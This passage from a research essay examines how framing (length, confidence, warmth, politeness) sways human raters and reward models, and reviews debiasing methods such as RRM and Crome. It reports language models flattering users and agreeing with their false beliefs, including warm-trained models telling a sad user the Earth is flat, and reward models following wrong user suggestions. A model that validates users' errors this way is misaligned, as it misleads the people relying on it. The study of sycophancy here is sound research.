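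The replication suggests that it could have. Participants rated a reply as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written it, whether or not one had. The highest ratings went to chatbot replies that participants thought were a physician's. Since the label doesn't change the reply, this looks like framing. But kind words can also be evidence that somebody cares, and a patient who thinks only a human can care about her has a reason to value the same words more from a doctor. If she just wants to feel less frightened, or to know whether to see a specialist, the label gives her no such reason. Politeness can be evidence about the writer as well as part of what makes a reply good, and only its value as evidence depends on who wrote the reply.

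### Too much protection

Sycophancy usually means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. Cheng and colleagues extended the idea in *ELEPHANT* (2025), using the theory of face. They define social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's face, and their method for measuring it now covers four behaviors:

1. validating the user's feelings or behavior
2. softening criticism or guidance
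3. accepting the user's description of a situation when it should be challenged
4. taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is

The eight language models in the study protected users' face far more often than human advisers did. For example, they used indirect language 87% of the time. The human advisers may have been too harsh, so this difference doesn't show that the models were too indirect. The polite reply about the café also softens its criticism, and that makes it a better reply. A tester has to know what the user needed to hear before calling the protection excessive.

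The fourth behavior is easier to judge. If two neighbors describe the same quarrel from opposite sides and the chatbot tells each that he is right and the other is wrong, it must have misled one of them, and a tester can know this without deciding who was right.

Sycophancy about facts is separate from social sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that a test of factual agreement and ELEPHANT's test ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on the factual test and the least on ELEPHANT's. A developer who tests for only one kind of sycophancy could easily miss the other.

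Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models for agreement with users, as they had for length and hedging. They took questions where a reward model scored the right answer highest and added a suggestion from the user. The table shows how often the model then agreed with the suggestion.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
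| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. All five models had picked the right answer before the user suggested anything, so an inability to identify it can't explain the mistakes in the middle column. The oldest model, DeBERTa, followed wrong suggestions about as often as right ones.

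Fein and colleagues then tried the repair that had worked for wordiness and hedging, which removes one direction from a reward model's internal numbers. Whenever it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other harm. One likely reason is that agreeing with the user is correct whenever the user is correct, so penalizing agreement also penalizes correct answers. This can't be the whole explanation, because hedging also suits some answers and not others, yet the repair worked better for hedging. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful information inside the reward models.

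### What warmth costs

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a chatbot friendlier affects its accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations more warmly, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts of each. They then trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version on questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

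The warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The increase also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference toward the chatbot | 5.2 points |
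| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 points |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model sympathizes and tells him he is right. The abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages.

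Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a test of school math and, with one exception, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so training hadn't made them worse in general. Their answers were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average increase in error rate only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

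The title of the 2025 preprint stated a stronger conclusion, that warmth training "makes" models less reliable. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 added GPT-4o to the cold training, and the share of comparisons in which cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones fell from about 90% to 79%, which is still a large majority.

But the experiment tested more than politeness. The warm rewrites could include empathy, informal language, words like "we" and validation of the user. Validation is already close to agreement, and a model that learns to validate people may well learn to validate their mistakes. The results are therefore weaker evidence about a chatbot that is merely courteous. The cold rewrites were also more direct and concise, so warmth was not the only difference between the two sets.

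An answer can be both warm and accurate. A chatbot can tell the man who feels down that it is sorry, and that the Earth is round. The difficulty arises in training, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. In human conversation, warmth often goes with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns warmth from human writing may also learn to avoid contradicting people. Raters may also reward warmth over correctness when the two conflict. Either reason would help explain why errors increased most when users were sad or mistaken, but neither easily explains the extra errors on plain trivia questions, where a correct answer hurts nobody's feelings.

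How much accuracy a chatbot loses also depends on how its developer makes it warm. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed three of the original models to be warm, without retraining them, accuracy usually fell less than it had with retraining, and the results were less consistent. But accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for one model when the question contained a false belief. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they haven't tested either. Rewarding both would also require approvers who can tell the polite reply about the café from the veiled one, and the man who asked for the reply gave the veiled one top marks.

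## Who decides which influences count as framing

Every counterfactual test described so far required someone to decide first what mattered, for example that typos were irrelevant, that a reader's time was important, or that the café owner needed to hear the word "no". A critic can therefore call the tests circular, because whoever makes that decision has already chosen which influences are framing, and the tests only measure how strong those influences are.

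Measuring these influences is still useful, since it would be hard to guess that DeepSeek-chat favors the second answer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first. But the measurements don't determine which influences count as framing. One might hope to infer this from enough of the approver's own choices.

### Why choices can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this hope fails. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only her policy $\pi$, which is what she does in each situation:

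$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose an approver always picks the longer of two answers with the same content, such as the wordy chicken recipe over the plain one. Here are three explanations.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | Longer answers | Picks what she wants |
| Error | Shorter answers | Picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Habit | Has no view on length | Picks the longer answer regardless |

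If a rater picks longer answers because she likes them, length is a reason for her. If she picks them by mistake or out of habit, length is framing. All three explanations predict the same choices, and more comparisons wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. Even then, for any reward function, some planner (a way of turning rewards into choices) would produce that policy. A counterfactual test doesn't solve this problem because it only reveals more of the policy.

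Choosing the simplest explanation of her behavior does not reliably identify what she wants, because some unhelpful explanations are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. In one unhelpful explanation, she wants whatever she does. In another, she wants nothing and acts anyway. Each needs only a few instructions beyond a description of her behavior, while a realistic explanation also has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Every explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which she wants the reverse and always acts against her wants. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are more complex rests on an informal argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann label a conjecture.

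Looking inside the approver may help, but less than one would expect. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that he has the one hand that beats hers. Somebody who examined her thoughts could tell which, but only if they already knew which part represented her chance of winning. Developers who look inside a reward model have the same difficulty. Fein and colleagues could find a direction for wordiness because they had already sorted the answers into wordy and concise ones.

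Breaking the tie takes a normative assumption, a claim about what people want or when they choose well that observation can't supply. A tester might assume that the approver chooses well when she has plenty of time and knows that both recipes contain the same eight facts. If she picks the plain one under those conditions, the tester can treat her earlier choice of the wordy one as an error. Xu and colleagues instead assumed that their terse and wordy versions were equally good.

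The result still allows some rulings to be better than others. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions. The dispute is about whose assumptions a tester should use when people disagree.

### The analyst

Economists have a similar problem when they use people's choices to judge what is good for those people. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes a choice situation as a pair $(X, d)$, where $X$ is the set of options and $d$ is an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that the analyst sets aside in judging welfare. Examples include the time of the choice, how the options are presented, and which option is the default. The paper counts $x$ as better than $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever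 the ancillary conditions.

Suppose an approver picks whichever of two recipes comes first. If order is an ancillary condition, her choices conflict, and neither recipe counts as better. If she picks a third recipe over each of them, whichever comes first, the third counts as better than both. The analyst doesn't have to guess her true preferences and never overrules a choice she makes consistently.

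The weakness is that somebody has to draw the line between $X$ and $d$. If the options are texts, length is a property of each option, and consistently choosing the wordy recipe means that it is better. If the options are the contents of the texts, length is a manner of presentation, so the plain and wordy recipes are the same option and a preference between them can't count for anything. The theory works equally well with either line.

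Bernheim and Rangel suggest drawing the line by asking what would change if somebody else made the choice. A red car is still red if another person picks it for you, so color belongs to the car. The time at which you choose does not carry over to their choice, so it is an ancillary condition. This test gives a sensible result for a rater who marks down a long answer because he wants to finish work. His hurry disappears if somebody else rates the answer, but the user still has to spend time reading it.

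But the user receives an answer's length, confidence, clarity and politeness no matter who picked the answer, so the test would treat all four as properties of the answer, even when the length is padding and the confidence is feigned. Bernheim and Rangel also allow the analyst to disregard choices that people made while confused or manipulated, but then she has to decide what counts as manipulation. They accept that analysts may decide this differently, and claim only that their method shows where analysts disagree.

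### Rational preference

John Broome's principle, that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, seems to offer a way to separate framing from reasons that doesn't depend on the analyst. Broome needed it because people can otherwise explain away any inconsistency. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular, but Maurice replies that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is cowardly, so it is a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Whether this defense works depends on whether it is rational to care about that difference.

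The principle gives the right result for order, since it can't be rational to prefer a recipe because of its place on the screen. But the plain and wordy recipes are different outcomes, because a cook may rationally want to save a minute.

However, the principle establishes only that the difference between the recipes may matter, not which recipe is better. An approver who prefers the wordy recipe can point out that even her critics consider the two different. To call her preference framing, the tester must also claim that a busy cook has no good reason to want extra words.

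The principle also can't be applied without a prior view of what is rational. If any preference is rational, any difference between answers can be a reason to approve one, and nothing is framing. If only the information in an answer can rationally matter, the widow's preference for a kind reply about her husband's bank account is an effect of framing too. People disagree about such standards even in abstract cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles.

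### The approver on reflection

A third possibility is to let the approver decide. The tester tells her what influenced her and asks whether she endorses that influence. An influence counts as a reason if she would endorse it and as framing if she would reject it.

An approver who gave the wordy recipe an extra point would probably withdraw it on learning that both recipes contained the same eight facts. A widow who learned that she had preferred a reply because it was kind would probably stand by that preference. Both verdicts are right, and both come from asking whether the person would endorse the preference after learning what influenced it. The answer can differ between people, since a student who needs 400 words can endorse a preference for length that a busy cook would reject.

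Suppose the approver learns only that she preferred an answer because it sounded sure. She can't tell whether to stand by that preference until she also knows whether this chatbot sounds surer when it is right. So the tester still has to decide which facts to give her, though this is easier than deciding how many points confidence deserves.

A more serious objection is that her reflective answer may itself be framed. A tester could describe the same influence as "you were swayed by padding" or "you preferred the fuller explanation" and get different answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from whatever cues are available. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Reflection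 doesn't always make people's views more stable, either. Some of Slovic and Tversky's participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

As in the test for order, the tester can ask the question under both descriptions. If the approver rejects the influence under both, it is framing, and if she endorses it under both, it is a reason. If her answer depends on the description, her reflection hasn't settled the matter. This is Bernheim and Rangel's rule again, with the wording of the question as the ancillary condition. Leaving some cases open seems better than deciding them by the tester's choice of words.

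People may also not know what influenced them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied PRISM, a public dataset of 1,396 people and 21 language models. Participants said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and helpfulness, then rated 29,347 of the models' answers. The survey had no question about length, but no other feature the researchers measured had a stronger association with the ratings. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher out of 100, after controlling for other features and for which model wrote it.

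Participants who said they cared more about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. But their stated priorities barely predicted how they would respond to concrete features of the text that were meant to capture those qualities. Longer answers also seemed more factual to them. An approver who learns that length influenced her may therefore sincerely reply that she was rewarding information, and the tester has to check whether the information was there.

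Concrete questions may work better than abstract ones. The more often participants had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations, the less weight they gave length, by 0.78 points per standard deviation. That reduction is small compared with 5.56, so even people who ask for brevity may go on rewarding length. These are associations in ratings that people gave for other purposes, and nobody told the participants about the effect of length and asked them to reconsider.

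### Standards written in advance

A developer can write down what a good answer is before running any test, instead of questioning each approver. This addresses the complaint that rulings are ad hoc, because a written rule can lead to a ruling its author didn't want. According to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic originally adopted a written constitution so that people could inspect a model's principles, which large-scale human feedback leaves implicit.

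OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI asks for thorough answers but treats redundant text as a waste of the user's time, and it prefers plain, direct wording. It ranks confident and hedged answers in the same order that Fein and colleagues require of reward models, and it ranks no answer below right answers and above wrong ones. It allows its models to show empathy, but not to flatter users or change position just to agree with them.

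Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 leaves more to the judgment of its model, Claude. Anthropic asks Claude to attend to users' unstated standards, which would include a suitable length, and criticizes needless caveats. Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has and avoid deliberate vagueness. It may deliver bad news compassionately as long as it doesn't mislead.

Both companies' standards would favor the polite reply about the café over the veiled one. They differ on the lucky guess about the treaty. OpenAI's ranking puts it first, but by Anthropic's standard it is faulty because the model claimed more confidence than it had. The difference may be smaller in practice, since OpenAI also wants its models to mention doubts that should affect what the user does.

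Whether something is "redundant" or "needless" is largely up to whoever is judging. The longer answer about exercise mentioned cortisol, which some readers would find redundant and others would find the most interesting part. Anthropic's guidance on manipulation uses something close to the reflective question. Under that guidance, it is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out.

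A written standard also has only as much authority as the people who wrote it. A company that profits when people stay on its site could write a standard that favors long, warm answers. Publishing the standard lets outsiders object to it, but Lambert points out that they can't check whether a company's models match the instructions it gave its raters.

### Approvers who disagree

Any single standard also has to account for approvers wanting different things. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) infers rules from people's choices. A language model proposes rules that might explain individual choices, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar rules, then uses a language model to apply each remaining rule to the answer pairs and measures how often it picks the answer that people chose. The table shows the results for four rules that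 might indicate bias, counting only the pairs to which each rule is relevant. Guessing would give 50%.

| Rule: pick the answer that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| has a numbered list | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| takes a definite stance without nuance | 57.1% | 49.1% |
| puts neutrality before information | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The rule about length does about equally well in both datasets, but the rule about neutrality reverses between them. PRISM's raters tended to choose the more neutral answer, while Chatbot Arena's voters tended to reject it. A developer who took either group's choices as the standard would call the other group's preference a bias.

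The disagreement may come partly from the questions. PRISM's designers asked for many conversations about values and controversial subjects, where neutrality is more often appropriate. The rule was relevant to 46.2% of PRISM's pairs, compared with 10.2% in Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues also caution that a rule can reproduce people's choices even if people weren't following it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found more such reversals when they compared seven datasets. They trained a program to find common differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated how it changed an answer's chance of winning with length held constant. Definitive, unqualified answers were 8 percentage points more likely to win on Reddit, while answers in PRISM that asserted definite opinions instead of staying neutral were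 8 points less likely to win. Reddit users also favored jokes and slang, which raters in PRISM and in an early Anthropic dataset disliked.

People on Reddit may be asking for something different, so Community Alignment, a dataset with enough ratings per person to compare individuals, gives clearer evidence that people themselves differ. Overall, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs, so a ruling that lists make answers better would be wrong for those raters.

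*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that a small set of preferences works across topics and datasets. This finding is compatible with the reversals if people mostly care about the same things but weight them differently.

A developer could try to learn how much each person values qualities such as length, but most people supply too little data. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much PRISM's participants cared about length. But with about six conversations per person, personal information improved predictions of participants' choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's choices together improved them by 1.11 points.

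Movva and colleagues suggest personalizing only features that pose little risk, such as paragraphs or lists, and leaving out political ones. They would overrule approvers on some other matters. The strongest preference they found in Chatbot Arena was a 31-point penalty for refusals, and voters often chose a toxic answer instead. When they reversed the recorded verdict in 1,000 such pairs, a reward model trained on the data got 46.2% of a set of safety comparisons right, up from 8.9%, and did no worse on other tasks. They could not have learned from the votes that they should make this change, so they had to decide for themselves that readers' preferences should settle formatting but not whether to favor toxic answers.

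## Tests that let relevance vary with context

No fixed rule about length suits both a beginner who needs a full recipe and an experienced cook who needs one temperature. Five test designs instead let the context determine how much a feature such as length should count.

| Design | What the tester varies | What the tester needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | One feature of an answer | Which version people prefer | Framing affects people too |
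| Changed request | The question that goes with an answer | Which question each answer was written for | Some framing depends on the question |
| Named attributes | One relevant attribute at a time | What matters for each question | Whoever names the attributes sets the standard |
| Changed validity | How reliable a sign the feature is | How often answers with and without it are good | It covers features only as evidence |
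| Disclosure | What the approver knows about the feature | What the feature indicates in this case | Approvers may just do what the tester seems to want |

Researchers have tried human baselines, changed requests and named attributes on reward models. The case for changed validity and disclosure rests mostly on argument.

### Asking people about each pair

Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterfactual pairs for five features, with 100 questions per feature, and asked people which version they preferred. The features were length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). Sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so those questions included one, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a vague answer is plainly worse.

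For each pair $i$, let $m_i$ be 1 if the model picks the version with more of the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Let $h_i$ be the same for the majority of three people. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

Skew is how often the model picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the one people made. A high skew is not a fault if people make the same choices. The design lets relevance vary with context because jargon can be welcome in some answers and not in others, and the tester doesn't have to say which.

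The four reward models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people picked it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Three chatbots used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs across the five features, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

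The reward models picked sycophantic answers nearly as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of the pairs, so similar skews don't guarantee similar choices.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models. For each feature, they made 500 to 1,000 training pairs by taking pairs in which neither answer had the feature and using GPT-4o to add it to the answer that raters had rejected. They kept the other answer as the winner. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models pick the better answer, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

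| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues think the training overcorrected for sycophancy and structure, because the reward models hadn't originally favored these features more than people did.

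The test lets a feature's relevance vary from pair to pair, but this training doesn't. In every new pair, the losing answer has the feature, so a reward model can reduce its training loss by scoring answers with the feature lower everywhere, even when the user asked for a list. The retraining in *RewardExplainer* (2026) has the same form, except that a program identifies the features to add. Discarding data is a cruder remedy, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that leaving out every training pair with a formatting bias substantially lowered a reward model's RewardBench score.

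Framing affects people too, so a human baseline can't detect framing effects that people and models share. The reward models' strong preference for lists counted as well calibrated because people shared it. If people like lists partly because lists look organized, people and models are making the same mistake. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive answers, and a reward model that overlooked the same errors would have a miscalibration of zero.

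The human majority is also an unreliable standard for some of these features. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three judges agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs that had a majority, and on fewer than one in four of the sycophancy pairs. Three people tossing coins would all agree on one in four. This comparison is rough because the judges could also call a tie, but a model that disagrees with such a majority isn't necessarily wrong. Agreement was highest for vagueness, where the judges were three of the researchers, who already regarded vagueness as a flaw.

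Correct answers are a firmer standard where they exist. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) gave each training pair more or less weight according to its effect on a reward model's benchmark results. It used the same collection of training pairs as Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where style favors a wrong answer and did not fall overall, although it fell on one group of safety questions. But a tester can't use correctness to judge whether a list suits a question or how kind a reply should be.

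### Changing the request

Suppose an approver gives the wordy chicken recipe one more point than the plain one. The tester then shows her the same two recipes as answers to the widow's question about her husband's bank account. Both are useless, so she has no reason to prefer either. If she still gives the wordy recipe an extra point, her preference for it doesn't depend on the request.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, turn this idea into training data. They distinguish a contextual signal, which depends on the question and the answers together, from context-free artifacts, which depend on the answers alone. Their examples of artifacts are length, formatting and stock phrases. For each question, they borrow two pairs of answers from other questions and label the new comparisons by two rules:

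1. An answer written for this question beats a borrowed one.
2. Two borrowed answers tie.

Each original comparison yields 14 new ones, eight under the first rule and six under the second. Liu and colleagues then keep a selection that an ordinary reward model judges wrongly or with low confidence. The method doesn't require anyone to specify which artifacts the reward model might exploit. In the original data, the longer answer won about 60% of the time, and adding the new comparisons made the lengths of winning and losing answers much more even.

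With the additions, the reward model's RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It rose most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning questions, from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, its choices averaged 1,770 characters, compared with 3,072 for the ordinary model.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how much of the question they can recover from the answer. They trained a program to take in an answer and reconstruct a numerical summary of the question. Each of its 20,000 training questions had four answers. Answers to the same question share its subject but differ in style, so the program does best by relying on what they share. Its error, $s$, is small when an answer keeps to the question. Lu and colleagues add this error to the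 reward model's training, which in theory changes the score from $r$ to

$$r - k\,s,$$

where $k$ sets how much keeping to the question matters.

To test the error measure, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 300 preferred answers, making half longer and half more sycophantic. The original had a smaller error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. But the preferred answer had a smaller error than the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is about chance. The error therefore shows whether an answer keeps to the question, not how good it is. Using it in training still improved the larger of two reward models from 83.2% to 86.8% on RewardBench. Given a long and a short version of the same answer, an ordinary reward model favored one length about three times in four, while theirs split almost evenly.

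This method may treat a correct refusal as off topic, for example when someone asks how to poison a neighbor. Lu and colleagues switch the signal off in extreme cases, about 7% of their training pairs, but accuracy on safety questions still fell slightly, from 89.7% to 88.2%. They also concede that a false answer on the right subject may earn credit. An answer that merely repeated the question presumably would too.

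Some framing depends on the question, which is a deeper problem for both methods. "Yes, the location is perfect" flatters the man with the café plan, but it wouldn't flatter someone who asked how to roast a chicken. His preference for that answer therefore depends on the request, and Liu and colleagues' definition would count it as part of the contextual signal. Lu and colleagues' result with sycophantic rewrites is some evidence that their method can detect flattery, but praise that would fit any question should be the easiest kind to detect, and agreement with a user's particular mistake the hardest.

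The division also misclassifies some relevant features as artifacts. Good spelling improves an answer to almost any question, but it counts as an artifact because it depends on the answer alone.

Liu and colleagues require ties only when both answers are off topic, which leaves another gap. A reward model could satisfy both rules and still add a point for length whenever an answer is on topic. It would then score the wordy recipe the same as the plain one when the question is about a bank account, but higher when the question is about chicken.

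### Naming what matters for each question

A developer can also start from the reasons and work out what should count for each question. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question and two answers, names five attributes that matter for this question and gives each a weight.
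2. For each attribute, it lists what would strengthen or weaken an answer.
3. It rewrites the preferred answer to be worse on one attribute at a time, and the rejected answer to be better on one at a time.
4. A check removes rewrites that changed too little or changed something else, and a filter keeps the pairs that an ordinary reward model finds difficult.
5. The reward model trains on the original pairs, the rewritten pairs and some ties.

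The ties pair two answers with an unrelated question, as in RRM. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the penalty for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. The rewritten pairs teach the reward model to respond to reasons, and the ties teach it to ignore other differences. Kim and colleagues' paired design for length has a similar aim, but Crome doesn't require its developers to name length or any other unwanted feature.

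The table compares three reward models built from the same language model. The last column gives their results on a version of RewardBench with changes that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrases, extra spaces and irrelevant comments.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Safety questions | Reasoning questions | Altered RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
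| Crome | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.7% |

Crome was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model on unused pairs from its training collection (74.0% against 74.6%), so its improvement didn't come from matching the verdicts in that collection more closely. RRM still beat Crome on difficult chat questions when the reward models scored each answer separately. When a weaker language model named the attributes and wrote the variants, Crome still scored higher than RRM on RewardBench, at 85.2%.

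In one of Srivastava and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. The language model gives accuracy a weight of 0.30, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.20, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.10. Elsewhere, the paper gives length, formatting and politeness as examples of spurious attributes. The weights treat format more sensibly than that list does, because this user asked for a table and an answer without one would be worse. For the widow's question, the model could include kindness among the attributes it weights.

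The example also shows how hard it is to change one attribute at a time. To make the preferred answer less clear, the language model deleted the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat. This made the answer less complete too, but the rewrite passed the check.

Crome's main weakness is that a language model decides which attributes matter. If that model is biased toward long answers, it may name "depth" for a question that needs one number, and the reward model will learn to reward depth there. The weights don't solve this, because the training penalty doesn't use them. Whether the difference is a better table or a better fact, the training pair records only which answer is better, not how much better it is. A person could review the attributes for a few hundred questions, but not easily for the roughly 60,000 pairs that Srivastava and colleagues started from.

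### Changing how reliable a feature is

When a feature matters as evidence, a tester can vary how good that evidence is. Suppose an approver who can't check the answers rates how likely each one is to be right, from 0 to 1. The tester tells her the track records of two sources.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers that are right | 90% | 70% |
| Hedged answers that are right | 60% | 70% |
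| Justified bonus for confidence | 0.30 | 0 |
| Bonus from Ana | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bonus from Ben | 0.28 | 0.03 |

If the tester used only source 1, Ana and Ben would both look sensible, and Ana would even seem a little cautious. But Ana knows that source 2's confident answers are no more reliable than its hedged ones, and she still adds the same 0.25 for confidence, which is framing. Ben is tracking reliability with small errors, since his bonus falls by 0.25 between the sources when it should fall by 0.30.

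The tester needs only the two records and the assumption that right answers are better than wrong ones, and doesn't have to decide whether confidence is good or bad. Unkelbach's experiment on reading ease came close to this design because it changed what easy reading indicated.

An approver has to know which source she is judging, but a reward model usually receives only a question and an answer. Suppose half the answers come from each source, and each source sounds confident half the time. Confident answers are then right 80% of the time and hedged ones 65%, so a reward model that can't distinguish the sources should add 0.15 for confidence to answers from either one. This flat bonus is too low for source 1 and too high for source 2, but it is the best the model can do without knowing the source. Before calling a flat bonus framing, a tester has to include the source's record in the reward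 model's input and establish that the model can use such information.

The same method works for length. In the earlier example, padding reduced length's validity as a sign of thoroughness from 42 percentage points to zero. If a thorough answer is worth one point, an approver who hasn't read the answers should reduce her bonus for length from 0.42 points to zero. If reading the extra words also takes time worth 0.05 points, her bonus should fall from 0.37 to −0.05.

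For clarity, the tester could compare student essays with a chatbot's answers. Students who understand a subject tend to write more clearly, while the chatbot in this test writes true and false answers equally clearly. It makes sense to reward clarity as a sign of truth in the essays but not in the chatbot's answers. This comparison tests only whether clarity is evidence of truth. To see whether clear writing helps the approver check an answer, the tester still has to compare right answers with wrong ones.

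Politeness shows the limit of the method. Let $v$ be how much more likely an answer with some feature is to be right, $k$ what being right is worth, and $d$ what the feature contributes in itself. The justified bonus is

$$v\,k + d.$$

Changing a feature's validity changes $v$ but not $d$. Suppose the widow gets advice from two banks, and polite replies are no more accurate than curt ones at either. She gives polite replies an extra 0.2 at both banks. Her bonus is constant, like Ana's, but she has made no mistake, because she values politeness for its own sake, which validity doesn't measure.

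A tester can partly separate the two terms by asking people whether a reply is correct and, separately, how good it is for them. Politeness shouldn't affect the widow's answer to the first question. Her answer to the second can legitimately include the 0.2, and no record of accuracy can show whether 0.2 is too much.

### Telling the approver what a feature indicates

Disclosure needs only one source. The tester records an approver's rating, tells her what the feature indicates in this case and asks her to rate the answer again. Suppose Ana and Ben had seen source 2 without its record, and both had added 0.25 for confidence. That would have been reasonable if most confident people they knew were usually right. After learning the record, Ben adds only 0.03, while Ana still adds 0.25. Ben had been missing a fact that Ana's preference doesn't depend on.

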